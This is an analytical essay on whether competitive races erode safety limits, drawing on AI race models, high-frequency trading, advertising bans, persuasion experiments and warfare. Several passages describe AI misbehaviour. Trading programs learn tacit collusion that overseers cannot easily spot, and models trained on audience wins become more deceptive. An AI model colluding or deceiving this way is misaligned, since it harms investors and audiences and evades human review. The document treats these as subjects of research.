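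Inspectors also have to check speed, not just safety. In the model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, making every developer devote 25% of its computing power to safety instead of 5% lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. Developers respond by racing faster, which offsets part of the benefit. If a common rule also limits speed, the risk is 4%. An arrangement such as the White House accord of September 2026, which audits safety but sets no limit on speed, would leave developers free to race. Disclosing capabilities could even do harm, since close rivals may take more risks when they learn how close they are. Inspectors can avoid some of that danger by reporting only whether a company has kept to the limit.

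Sharing the prize undermines premise 1. In the prisoner's dilemma table, if a firm that defects alone has to give 2 of its 5 to the firm that held back, it keeps 3, no more than it would get from mutual restraint. The firm that held back gets 2, more than the 1 it would get by joining the race. With any larger transfer, limiting is a firm's best choice whatever the other firm does. In the three-developer model, cutting the prize from half of the total value to a quarter reduces the share of computing power used for research from 50% to about 8%, and the risk from 75% to 49%.

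Developers could share the technology instead. If all of them published every finding about capabilities immediately, none could get ahead, and in the same model they would slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice they would publish late and withhold some findings, and foreign rivals could use whatever they did publish. Developers could also promise to share money, but the winner would have to honor that promise after winning, and the more decisive the win, the less anyone could do to enforce it. Military advantage is even harder to divide than money.

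Penalties reduce what an actor gains by going without the limit, so they bear on premise 4, that each actor would rather accept the danger than lose. In the prisoner's dilemma table, a penalty of more than 2 is enough to deter a breach if the authorities catch every one. If they catch half, the penalty has to exceed 4, and if they catch one in ten, it has to exceed 20. A government can impose such fines on companies within its borders, withdraw their licences or prosecute their managers. No authority has comparable power over governments. A fine also does little to deter a company that expects its breach to make it too powerful to punish, or one that would be bankrupt anyway if it lost.

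States can also threaten sabotage. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites two proposals in which the United States and China would each hold back because the other could disable or destroy its data centres. Such a threat undermines premise 1 by making a breach unlikely to win anything. In the example of the decisive win, a breach was worth 50. If the rival can stop four out of five attempts, a breach is worth only 10 on average, and the patience needed for restraint falls from 0.94 to 0.7.

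The threat works only if the rival discovers the project in time and is willing to attack. It may not be willing, since an attack on a nuclear power's data centres could start a war worse than losing the race. If it is willing, it could start the same war by attacking in response to a false alarm. The threat also gives each state a reason to hide its data centres or put them underground, which makes verification harder.

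An agreement that takes effect only when every rival has joined removes one reason to refuse, the fear of being the only one to hold back. Suppose the two firms in the prisoner's dilemma table can sign a contract that binds both or neither. Each firm gets 3 if both sign and 1 otherwise. Signing is never worse than refusing and may be much better, so even firms that don't trust each other can safely sign. The contract still needs inspectors and penalties once it is in force, because without them each firm could gain by breaking it.

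Requiring everyone to join also gives each actor a veto. If eight firms each have a 90% chance of signing, independently, the chance that all eight sign is 43%. An agreement that needs only seven has an 81% chance of taking effect, but if exactly seven sign, the eighth competes against rivals that have all slowed down.

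## Financial prediction and trading

Computers have run most share trading for years, and some safety limits have survived there despite intense competition. The pessimistic argument should be strongest in this market. Pilz and colleagues name trading among the contests in which a slightly better system may earn far more than its rivals. But traders compete in at least two ways. In latency arbitrage, they race to react first to news that all of them can see. In slower prediction, they try to work out something about future prices that others have missed. Premise 1, that rewards depend on rank, fits latency arbitrage far better than slower prediction.

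Latency arbitrage is profiting from a mismatch between prices that exists because some prices update late. Trading firms post quotes, which are standing offers to buy or sell at a stated price. When the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, jumps in Chicago, quotes elsewhere for funds that track the index are briefly out of date. Other firms rush to buy at the old price while the firm that posted the quote rushes to cancel it. The exchange processes messages one at a time, so the first to arrive gets the whole trade, however small its lead.

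In slower prediction, a forecast also loses its value once others have it, because their buying moves the price. But a firm that correctly forecasts the price of copper takes nothing from one that correctly forecasts the price of a bank's shares, so many firms can profit at once. They can also profit from very small advantages. *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"* (Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill, 2021) quotes Robert Mercer, former co-head of Renaissance Technologies, as saying "we're right 50.75 percent of the time". If each correct forecast gains $100 and each wrong one loses $100, a firm with that record makes an average of $1.50 a trade. A rival that is right 51% of the time makes $2, but the first firm still makes its $1.50 unless they are trading on the same forecasts. One executive's remark is weak evidence about a whole industry, but it is hard to reconcile with a contest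 in which only the best forecaster makes money.

### Why faster technology did not remove the profit

*The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (Cramton, Budish and Shim, 2015) found that the profit from each latency arbitrage opportunity hardly changed as more firms became fast. The paper studied the S&P 500 futures contract and a fund that tracks the same index. Between 2005 and 2011, the typical opportunity to profit from a mismatch between the two shortened from 97 milliseconds to 7, so a firm needed faster technology to win. *The Need for (Trading) Speed* (Romero, 2015) gives the same durations.

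Suppose five equally fast firms trade a share, and one of them is offering to sell at $100 when news raises the share's value to $101. That firm sends a cancellation and the other four send orders to buy. Each message is equally likely to arrive first, so the firm that posted the quote loses a dollar a share four times out of five. If all five firms buy equipment that is twice as fast, the odds stay the same. If only one buys it, that firm wins every race, and if the other four buy it, the fifth wins none. Each firm therefore does better by buying the equipment whatever the others do, as long as it costs less than a fifth of the total prize.

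The race among trading firms to buy faster equipment is a prisoner's dilemma. The total profit available depends on how often prices jump and how many shares are on offer at an outdated price, and faster equipment changes neither. Investors pay for the race, because firms that post quotes cover their expected losses by widening the gap between the prices at which they buy and sell.

### Measuring the races

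Ordinary market data record trades and changes to quotes, so they leave out the traders who arrived too late. Aquilina and colleagues obtained about 2.2 billion messages from the London Stock Exchange, including the failed ones, covering 350 large companies over 43 trading days in 2015. They counted a race when at least two participants tried to take or cancel the same quote, at least one succeeded and one failed, and the attempts were too close together for the second participant to have been reacting to the first.

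Shares in each of the 100 largest companies had about one race per minute. The winner most often beat the runner-up by 5 to 10 microseconds, or millionths of a second. A typical share's races lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day, yet they accounted for about 22% of the value traded. In about 4% of races, the message that reached the exchange first lost because of small random delays inside the exchange's computers.

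The average race was worth only about £2. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races cost other traders about £53 for every £1 million traded, and that eliminating them would make trading about 17% cheaper. They estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in total in Britain and $5 billion a year in share markets worldwide. The worldwide figure is much less certain because they extrapolated it from nine weeks on one exchange, and their alternative estimates range from $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion.

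Three firms won about 55% of the races, and six won 82%. The same three were the first losers in roughly two thirds of races. The most successful firm won 21% and was the first loser in another 18%. A single race is strictly winner-take-all, but over a day several firms share the prize, because luck decides which of the fastest ones gets there first. A firm outside that group wins very little. A firm inside it that adds a safety check taking a few microseconds may lose many more races than one, since it has to make the check every time.

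### Two traders with equal forecasts

Suppose Firm A's computer sends its own orders. Firm B's computer makes exactly the same forecasts, but a person has to approve each order, which takes a minute. If 10,000 shares are on offer at $100 when public news raises their value to $101, Firm A buys them all and makes $10,000. Firm B gets nothing, even if its reviewer takes only a second.

Now suppose both computers forecast, from data that nobody else has analysed, that a share priced at $100 will be worth $101 by the end of the week. Each firm wants 10,000 shares, and buying that many raises the price by 10 cents. Firm A buys first, pays $100.05 on average and makes $9,500. Firm B starts buying at $100.10, pays $100.15 on average and makes $8,500. If they had bought together, they would have made $9,000 each. Approval therefore costs Firm B $500, which is less than 6% of that $9,000, plus the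 reviewer's wages. Premise 2 could still be true if this loss were enough to change Firm B's rank, but the rank hardly matters without premise 1.

Approval takes a much larger share of the profit when the forecast is worth less. If both firms expect the share to reach only $100.12, Firm A makes $700 on its 10,000 shares, while Firm B can buy only 2,000 before the price reaches $100.12 and makes $20. Approval also costs more when the forecast loses value quickly. During a one-minute review, a forecast that loses half its value every hour loses about 1%, while one that loses half its value every second becomes effectively worthless.

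Firm B can lose less time by having a person approve the strategy once and set limits on order size, shares held and losses. The computer can then trade within those limits without further approval, though checking each order against them takes some microseconds. That delay hardly matters for a forecast about the end of the week, but it can decide a race to trade first.

### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, the American broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because one of its programs lacked such a limit. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how it happened. Knight handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. Its order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until it had filled the original order.

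Knight had changed the router to take part in a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that morning. The new code reused a switch that had once activated a function Knight stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter used to determine when this function had completed an order, and had not tested the function since. In late July 2012, a technician copied the new code to seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth. Knight did not have a second technician check the work.

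When the market opened, the eighth server activated the old function, which kept sending orders no matter how many shares Knight had already traded. In about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into over 4 million trades in the shares of 154 companies. Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own.

Knight's staff were supposed to monitor its trading. An internal system had sent them 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these as alerts and staff generally didn't read them. After the opening, senior employees saw the unwanted shares accumulating but could not quickly tell where they came from. Their monitoring program could not stop orders, and it did not display the limits Knight had set, so the person watching had to know them. The account that received the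 shares had a $2 million limit, but no automatic control enforced it. At the average rate the positions grew, Knight would have passed that limit in about a second.

The router was a simple program, far less capable than a modern AI system. Its failure shows how much harm a fast system can do when nothing limits its actions, and how little human oversight helps at that speed. It is weaker evidence that competition leads firms to drop safety limits. The SEC does not attribute the missing controls to a race for speed, and one of Knight's trading groups automatically shut down certain strategies when losses exceeded a limit. Knight seems to have neglected the router's controls, and there is no sign that it gave them up to stay competitive.

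A firm could still rationally go without a limit. Suppose an automatic check would cost it $10 million a year in lost races, and without the check it has a 1% chance each year of losing $460 million. Its expected loss is $4.6 million a year, so it does better without the check. At a 3% chance, the expected loss is $13.8 million, and the check is worth having. But if the firm has only $200 million to lose, its own expected loss is just $6 million because its creditors bear the rest, so it again does better without the check. For a firm that doesn't race, the check costs almost nothing and is worthwhile even when the risk is small.

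### Limits that bind everyone, and limits that do not

Trading limits may last because they bind all rivals at once, so no firm falls behind by accepting them. The history of pre-trade checks partly supports this. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago described how trading firms gained speed through "unfiltered sponsored access", which let them send orders to an exchange under a broker's name without going through the broker's checks. In November 2010 the SEC adopted a rule requiring every broker with access to an exchange to have controls that block erroneous orders and orders above preset financial limits. The rule took effect the following July.

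The rule did not end the pressure to cut checks. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) is based on interviews with more than 30 brokers, trading firms, exchanges and other participants. Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer checks to some strategies than to others to save time. Some brokers advertised how fast they could check an order. Two thirds of the firms that traded with their own money, and every exchange interviewed, had experienced at least one algorithm running out of control.

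Knight also broke the rule for more than a year before its failure. It later paid $12 million to settle the charges, less than 3% of what it had already lost in the market, in the first case brought under the rule (SEC, 2013). A firm that suspects its rivals of ignoring a rule gets little reassurance from the fact that it officially applies to everyone.

Checks that run on an exchange's own computers come closer to binding every firm. If the exchange takes 20 microseconds to check each order, every order is delayed equally and the sequence stays the same, so no firm gains by objecting. Circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp price move, have the same advantage. In March 2012, a software fault at the exchange BATS drove Apple's share price down 9%, and trading in the shares stopped for five minutes, during which no firm could get ahead by trading Apple there. But exchanges compete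 with one another, and the Chicago Fed found that the number and speed of their checks varied.

People at every level of the industry told the Chicago Fed's researchers that they were looking to regulators to set standards for managing risk. Firms in a trust dilemma would want this, since each could then accept a limit without fearing that its rivals would refuse to. But these statements may not reflect what the firms want, because it is easy to express support for regulation to a central bank.

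However, firms also adopt limits to protect themselves, without waiting for their rivals. A broker that clears trades is financially responsible for its customers' orders, so it has reason to cap them. Some trading firms set limits for the whole firm, and their individual traders set stricter ones for themselves. One firm in the Chicago Fed's interviews added more checks after an algorithm ran out of control, but the repair introduced a new bug that caused a second incident. Customers can also punish carelessness. After Knight's failure, three large retail brokers temporarily stopped sending it orders.

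Limits therefore survive only partly because they bind every firm. A firm has reason to keep a limit that protects its own money and blocks few trades, even if its rivals don't. But when a limit makes a firm lose races to trade first, the firm needs its rivals to accept the limit too. The Chicago Fed found firms reducing their checks on strategies that depend on winning these races.

### Changing the race

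A delay that applies equally to everyone protects the firms that run safety checks during it, but it does not end the race. The exchange IEX has a "speed bump" that delays orders by 350 microseconds. *Will the Market Fix the Market?* (Budish, Lee and Shim, 2019) points out that ordinary quotes on IEX are as exposed to latency arbitrage as on any other exchange, because the fastest firm still arrives first. The delay protects only hidden orders whose prices automatically follow the market, since the exchange can update them before the delayed orders arrive.

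The Chicago Stock Exchange proposed briefly delaying orders to take a quote, but not messages from the firms posting and cancelling quotes. This would have let those firms cancel outdated quotes before other traders could take them. The large exchanges and several high-speed trading firms opposed the proposal, and the exchange eventually withdrew it.

Cramton and colleagues recommend going further and replacing continuous trading with frequent batch auctions. An exchange would collect orders for, say, a tenth of a second and then match them all at a single price. A firm that is 10 microseconds faster than its rival would gain from its speed only if news broke just before a batch closed, so that its order got in and its rival's did not. This would happen about once in 10,000 times. Otherwise both orders would be in the same auction, and the firms would have to compete on price. If several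 firms wanted shares on offer at $100 and worth $101, they would bid the price up towards $101, and the firm that posted the offer would lose little.

Batch auctions would reduce the safety tax on automatic checks almost to nothing, because a check that takes 50 microseconds would make a firm miss a batch only about once in 2,000 times. The auctions would not help Firm B, whose reviewer takes a minute to approve an order, because 600 auctions would pass in the meantime. In a letter to the US futures regulator, Budish, Cramton and Shim said that batching would also probably make markets less vulnerable to very brief crashes, since firms would offer to trade more shares at each price.

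Exchanges have had little reason to adopt batch auctions themselves. Budish and colleagues estimate that the large American exchanges earned only about $200 million a year from trading fees in regular hours. They earned around $1 billion in 2018 from selling speed, mainly by renting out space beside their computers and selling fast data feeds. An exchange that introduced batch auctions could attract more trading, but its success would encourage the others to copy it, and all of them would lose income from selling speed. All 13 American stock exchanges still used continuous trading in early 2019. Because the exchanges' reluctance to change helps keep the traders' race for speed going, a regulator who wanted to end the race would probably have to bind the exchanges as well as the trading firms.

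### AI systems as traders

Bank supervisors have long dealt with flawed models through model-risk management, in which each bank tests and oversees the models that it relies on. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, argue that this is not enough for AI agents built on the same underlying model. (Both work for the US Federal Reserve system, but the paper is preliminary and gives only their own views.)

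Suppose 50 firms each use a trading system with a 1% chance of a serious fault in any year. If the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more firms fail in the same year is less than one in a billion. If all 50 systems use the same model and the fault lies in that model, there is a 1% chance that they all fail together. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and each firm's tests might show the same 1% risk. Knight's error was confined to one firm, and other traders could take the opposite side of its trades. This would have been harder if their systems had been making the same mistake.

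Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring and detection after the fact cannot remove this shared risk, and that firms need to limit their dependence on any single model beforehand. For irreversible harm, the conclusion follows largely from the assumption that review cannot stop the harmful action in time. Knight's 45 minutes of faulty orders make that assumption plausible for fast trading with poor controls, but an automatic limit could have stopped most of them. The paper's numbers are only illustrative, so a regulator cannot use them to estimate the size of the shared risk.

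The paper also gives a reason to doubt that self-protection is enough. In its model of cyberattacks that spread between firms, each firm spends too little on prevention because much of the benefit goes to the others. Similarly, a trading firm has good reason to cap its own losses, as Knight should have done, but less reason to pay extra for an unusual model to help keep the whole market from failing at once. A common rule could correct this, unless it led every firm to adopt the same approved model.

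AI traders could also harm investors by holding back from competing. Suppose two firms use programs that learn by trial and error how wide a gap to set between their buying and selling prices. Either could win more trade by narrowing its gap, but both would earn less if both did. As in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a program that gives enough weight to later rounds could learn to keep its gap wide and to punish a rival that narrows its own. The two programs would then be colluding without being told to and without exchanging messages.

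Such collusion is not inevitable, since the programs might not link a rival's narrow gap to their own earlier move, or other firms might enter the market and undercut them both. But a human overseer would find it hard to spot. A reviewer who approved each order would see a reasonable price every time, and a firm that tested its program alone would find nothing wrong, because the collusion appears only when the two programs trade against each other.

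## Advertising and persuasion

Advertisers, like high-speed traders, can spend a lot of money just to stay level with one another. If two airlines fly the same route and their advertising only leads travellers to switch between them, the contest is zero-sum. But people can also learn from an advertisement about a product they had never heard of, which enlarges the market, or find out that a shop is cheaper than the one next door, which saves them money.

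In *Advertising bans*, Motta (2011) calls the first of these benefits the expansion effect, the extra demand that advertising creates at given prices. Advertising also changes prices. Motta cites studies which found that glasses cost more in American states that banned opticians from advertising them. Brand advertising tends to raise prices, because a smoker attached to one brand won't switch to save a few cents. He also notes that most studies found little or no effect of advertising on total tobacco consumption. If they are right, cigarette advertising mostly moved smokers between brands, which is fairly close to a zero-sum contest.

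### The spending game

Suppose two firms compete for a market worth *V* in profit before advertising costs, and each firm's share of the market equals its share of the advertising. This is the contest success function with *r* = 1 and with spending in place of capability. If Firm A spends *a* and Firm B spends *b*, then

Firm A's profit = *V* × *a*/(*a* + *b*) − *a*

An extra dollar raises Firm A's share by *b*/(*a* + *b*)², so Firm A increases its spending until *V* × *b*/(*a* + *b*)² falls to 1. The firms are alike, so in equilibrium both spend the same amount, *x*. The condition becomes *V*/(4*x*) = 1, so *x* = *V*/4.

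If the market is worth $100 million, each firm spends $25 million, wins half the market and keeps $25 million. If neither advertised, each would still win half the market but keep $50 million, a gain of *V*/4. But neither firm benefits from cutting its spending alone. A firm that halved its spending while its rival carried on would win a third of the market and keep only $20.8 million. If both agreed to stop, a firm that broke the agreement by spending $1 million would take the whole market. The waste is greater with five firms. Each spends $16 million and keeps $4 million, when it could have kept $20 million if none advertised.

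This contest is not at all steep, yet the two firms together still spend half of the prize competing for it. Firms can therefore get stuck in a race that they would all like to leave even if Premise 1, that the best performer takes nearly everything, is false. Each firm spends *rV*/4, so a steeper contest makes the race more expensive, and at *r* = 2 the two firms together spend the entire prize.

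In the same game, a government ban on only the most effective medium does not by itself reduce spending. Suppose a dollar of television advertising does as much as two dollars of print, and a ban on television moves both firms to print. Each firm's advertising is now half as effective per dollar, but so is its rival's, so each still spends *V*/4. The ban saves the firms money only if it also shrinks the prize, makes the contest less steep or leaves them nowhere else to advertise.

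### The cigarette advertising ban

The United States banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 2 January 1971. In 1969 the tobacco companies had offered to stop broadcasting advertisements together if Congress exempted their agreement from antitrust law. Companies in the spending game would make the same kind of offer, because each would gain if they all stopped but lose if it stopped alone.

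Tobacco companies' spending on advertising dropped sharply after the 1971 ban but passed its old level within five years, according to Qi (2011), *The Impact of Advertising Regulation on Industry*, which used company data that tobacco lawsuits had made public. The later journal version, *The impact of advertising regulation on industry*, attributes 74% of the increase after the ban to the dynamics of the industry and 26% to learning. The companies had moved their money to print, as *The Effect Of The 1971 Advertising Ban On Behavior* (1999) reports, and by the 1980s most of it went on discount coupons and payments to retailers. The spending game predicts this sort of recovery but does not explain why it took five years.

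Spending more does not prove that the companies were worse off, since they may have spent the money better. *The effect of marketing regulations on efficiency* compares the industry's actual mix of labour, materials and marketing in each year from 1963 to 2002 with the cheapest mix that could have produced the same output. Before the ban, broadcasting carried about 70% of the industry's advertising messages. The study estimates that the industry as a whole would have minimized its costs with no broadcast advertising, and that the average gap between actual and minimum cost fell by about 48% after the ban. This is good evidence that the companies had been overspending on television, but weaker evidence about the ban's effect, because the study has no comparison industry and only eight years of data from before the ban.

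Economists disagree about whether the ban on cigarette TV advertising raised tobacco companies' profits. *Competition and the Cigarette TV Advertising Ban* (Eckard, 1991) concluded that the ban reduced competition among the companies, and found higher profits afterwards. *Event Studies of Regulation and New Results* (Lamdin, 1999) looked at share prices instead and found no such gain, contrary to an earlier study that used the same kind of evidence. Share prices are a difficult test here because investors had expected the ban, so part of its effect may have reached prices before Congress voted. Investors may also have seen the ban as a sign of harsher laws to come.

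The ban also ended most of the broadcast anti-smoking advertising, which the companies disliked. From 1968 to 1970, broadcasters had to air one anti-smoking advertisement for every four cigarette advertisements, according to *Re-interpreting the effect of an advertising ban on cigarette smoking*. A 1979 article from the Cato Institute called the ban "one of the neater examples of industry's using regulation for its own purposes". Any rise in profits after 1971 might therefore have come from the end of the anti-smoking campaign rather than the end of the advertising race.

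Motta gives a reason to doubt that firms usually profit from an advertising ban. In his model, advertising makes similar products seem different, which lets firms charge more. Without it, they have to compete on price. A ban raises profits only in what he calls "rather extreme" circumstances, when the products are already very different and advertising hardly enlarges the market. In the spending game, this means the ban can shrink *V*. Each firm keeps $25 million with advertising, so it gains from a ban only if the market is still worth more than $50 million without it. Motta points out that companies and their trade associations are often the main opponents of advertising bans, which is hard to explain if bans reliably raise their profits.

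Still, the cigarette companies did stay off television. The limit bound all of them, and anyone with a television set could have caught a company that broke it. An agreement to limit AI training would be much harder to check. The companies' response also suggests that if all developers had to limit one kind of capability, they might compete harder in other ways.

### Which firms a common limit favours

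A limit that applies to every firm can still change how they rank. A new brand needs advertising to become known, while an old brand can benefit for years from its past advertising. *Advertising Restrictions and Competition in the Children's Breakfast Cereal Industry* found that older, better-known cereals gained market share from newer ones when Quebec banned advertising directed at children. *Effects of a Television and Radio Advertising Ban* (1986) found that American smokers became more likely to keep buying the same brand after the 1971 ban on broadcast cigarette advertising, but also more sensitive to price.

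Earlier limits on cigarette advertising had a similar effect. In the years before the broadcast ban, the US Federal Trade Commission stopped companies from making health claims or advertising tar and nicotine levels. The industry's share prices recovered afterwards, but large firms benefited more than small ones, according to *The industry effects of information and regulation*.

A leading firm may therefore ask for a common limit to stop a wasteful race or to freeze the race while it is ahead. A smaller rival that suspects the second motive has a reason to refuse even if it trusts everyone to comply, so inspections would not persuade it. It would need compensation for the market share it gives up.

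### Training a model to win an audience

The cigarette companies competed through budgets. A company that uses AI to write its advertisements can also compete by training the AI on whatever customers respond to. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how such training affects a model's honesty. They had two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, write sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about real news stories. They instructed the models to stay truthful.

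GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, simulated the audience by playing 20 characters, who each read two competing messages and chose one. El and Zou then trained the models on the winning messages. In a second version of the training, which usually worked better, the models also learned to predict what the characters thought of each message. A larger model, GPT-4o, checked the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the second version, where a 50% win rate means no improvement.

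| Task and model | Win rate against the untrained model | False or misleading messages before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

Deception rose in five of the six cases. In one, a trained model wrote that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention silicone. The largest increase was in disinformation, from about 17 to about 49 of 1,024 posts. El and Zou report this as a 188.6% rise, which is accurate but makes the increase sound larger than it was. They also pair a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different training methods. The model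 that gained 6.3 points in sales became 5.7% more deceptive.

The simulated customers were a reasonable guide to what real people would choose. When El and Zou showed people pairs of product descriptions, the trained Llama model's version won 520 times out of 925, or 56.2%, almost exactly its win rate in the simulation. That test covered only sales and first impressions. A real customer who receives the wrong watch case can return it, leave a bad review or complain to a regulator, and El and Zou accept that real users might punish invented claims. The rise in deception also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated characters by age, income and similar facts instead of by life story, populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches still increased, but disinformation in campaign statements did not change on average.

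The experiment is decent evidence that competition for an audience can make a model less honest without anyone intending it. It does not establish premise 2, because El and Zou did not measure how honesty would have affected the model's win rate. That would have required training a second model for the same audience with a penalty for false claims, and comparing how often each model won. Llama's social media posts give some reason for optimism, since they became both more popular and more accurate.

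### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to measuring what a developer loses by limiting a system. Researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and other institutions ran four experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system that argued for it, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The researchers compared the change in ratings with the change among participants who had chatted with an AI system about something non-political.

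The human persuaders had an incentive to do well, since the best in most groups won prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the topics and were paid to research them. Some later returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI system that had beaten them.

| Human persuaders | Change in opinion, in points | Extra change with AI |
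|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI system by 21.3 pence.

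Hackenburg and colleagues also tested the AI when it was limited to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Without the limit, the AI wrote about 294 words per reply and answered almost instantly, while the debaters wrote about 54 words and took a minute and a half. The limit reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points, or about 30%, and eliminated its advantage over the coached debaters. A campaign that accepted this limit would still have a persuader as good as a coached champion, but it would be clearly worse off than a rival with an unlimited one, so Premise 2 is true for this limit.

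A limit on lying might reduce persuasion much less. The persuaders who changed the most minds were those who made the most factual claims, and the AI made about 37 per conversation, compared with about 12 when limited. Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants mostly couldn't tell them apart. A system that replaced each false claim with a true one should therefore persuade about as well, if it could find enough true ones. This is an inference from correlations, since nobody deliberately varied accuracy. It also means a campaign gains little by being honest, because its audience mostly won't notice.

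Each participant heard from only one side, so the experiments cannot show whether a better persuader wins a contest, or what happens when both sides have the same AI. If their efforts cancel out, both campaigns pay for the AI and neither gains an advantage, as in the spending game. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power might then shift to the companies that supply the AI, which could decide what positions it will argue for. The gains from persuasion also fade. In September 2026, five to ten months after the conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and its effect on donations had vanished. An advertiser would have to keep paying to maintain such a gain, but a campaign needs it only on election day, when a small majority is enough to win the office.

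Some developers already restrict this kind of use. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material, the company's system rejected the job. They met no comparable barrier for sales or social media. But the two models in their main experiment were open ones that anyone can download and train, so a campaign that OpenAI turns away could train one of those instead.

### Limits on tracking and targeting

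Online advertisers also compete over how much they know about each customer. Since April 2021, Apple has required iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. The finance chief of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, told investors in February 2022 that Apple's changes would reduce the company's revenue that year by about $10 billion. The changes also hurt small businesses that relied on Meta to find customers.

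The limit also applied to Meta's competitors on the iPhone, but it did not hurt them equally. A search engine can choose an advertisement based on the words a person has just typed, so it has less need to know what they did elsewhere. Apple sells advertising itself, and in March 2025 the French competition authority fined it €150 million because it considered the way Apple had set up the permission system needlessly burdensome for other companies' apps. The limit slowed Meta only for a while. Its revenue fell by about 1% in 2022 and then grew by 16% in 2023. The limit itself has lasted because Apple can remove any app that ignores it and did not depend on tracking for its own business.

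The European Union has used law instead. Its Digital Services Act bans online platforms from targeting advertisements at children by profiling them, or at anyone by using sensitive information such as religion or health. A separate law, in force since October 2025, restricts the targeting of political advertisements. No platform can lawfully use the banned methods to win customers from another. Google and Meta responded to the second law by no longer carrying political advertising in the EU. Much of the burden therefore fell on campaigns, and probably most on new parties that voters did not yet know.

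The effect of targeting limits on AI's persuasiveness is less clear than the industry's complaints suggest. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes conflicting evidence. One group of researchers found that messages tailored to a person's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, while another, led by Hackenburg, found only small effects. If the second group is right, an AI advertiser could give up personal data and lose little persuasive power. Finding people who might want the product is a different task, and personal data may matter much more for it.

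### Advertising in chatbots

AI developers also have to decide whether to sell advertising in their products. In 2024 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called advertising a "last resort" for the company. In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT for American users on its free plan and its cheapest paid plan. The company promised to label the advertisements, keep them separate from the answers and not let them influence what the model wrote.

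Anthropic announced the following month that Claude would stay free of advertising, and it ran Super Bowl commercials that mocked the idea of a chatbot with ads. Anthropic gives up less revenue by this choice than OpenAI would, because it earns most of its money from businesses and subscribers and has far fewer free users to pay for. It can also use the absence of ads to attract customers. Its promise is therefore weak evidence that a company will make a costly sacrifice when its competitors do not.

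OpenAI's narrower promise, to keep advertisers from influencing answers, may be harder to keep. Advertisers pay more for a chatbot that holds people's attention and sends them to the advertiser's shop. A company that trains its model to do either would be repeating El and Zou's experiment with real customers, and could break the promise without anyone deciding to. A breach would also be hard for outsiders to prove, since they can see that ChatGPT recommended a hotel but not whether it would have done so without the advertising.

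## Warfare

The pessimistic argument is strongest in war. Premise 4, that an actor would rather bear the risk of an unlimited system than lose, is easier to believe when losing means conquest. A company that loses customers to a better advertiser can try to win them back, but a conquered state may never regain its independence. Premise 3, that some rival will refuse the limit, is harder to rule out because no court or police force can make states keep their promises. States also hide their best weapons, so each has to guess what its rivals can do.

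### Extinction or defeat

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, Mantas Mazeika and Thomas Woodside illustrate premise 4 with hypothetical probabilities. A military leader might estimate that making weapons more autonomous carries a 10% chance of losing control of superhuman AI systems, or that automating research on biological weapons carries a 10% chance of leaking a deadly pathogen. The same leader might expect a 99% chance of losing a war without these developments. People at war often see it as a struggle for existence, so Hendrycks and his colleagues argue that rational actors may accept a 10% chance of human extinction over a 99% chance of defeat.

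Whether this is rational depends on how much worse extinction is than defeat. Count victory as 0, defeat as a loss of 1 and extinction as a loss of *E*. A leader who holds back expects to lose 0.99. Suppose that a leader who goes ahead is then evenly matched with the enemy. That leader has a 10% chance of extinction and a 45% chance of defeat, so going ahead is better if

0.1*E* + 0.45 < 0.99, and therefore *E* < 5.4

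A leader who expects to die either way, and cares about nothing else, would put *E* close to 1 and accept the risk. Someone who also counted the people of neutral countries, or future generations, would put it far above 5.4 and refuse. Hendrycks and his co-authors are right that a rational leader may accept the risk, but a leader doesn't have to accept it to be rational.

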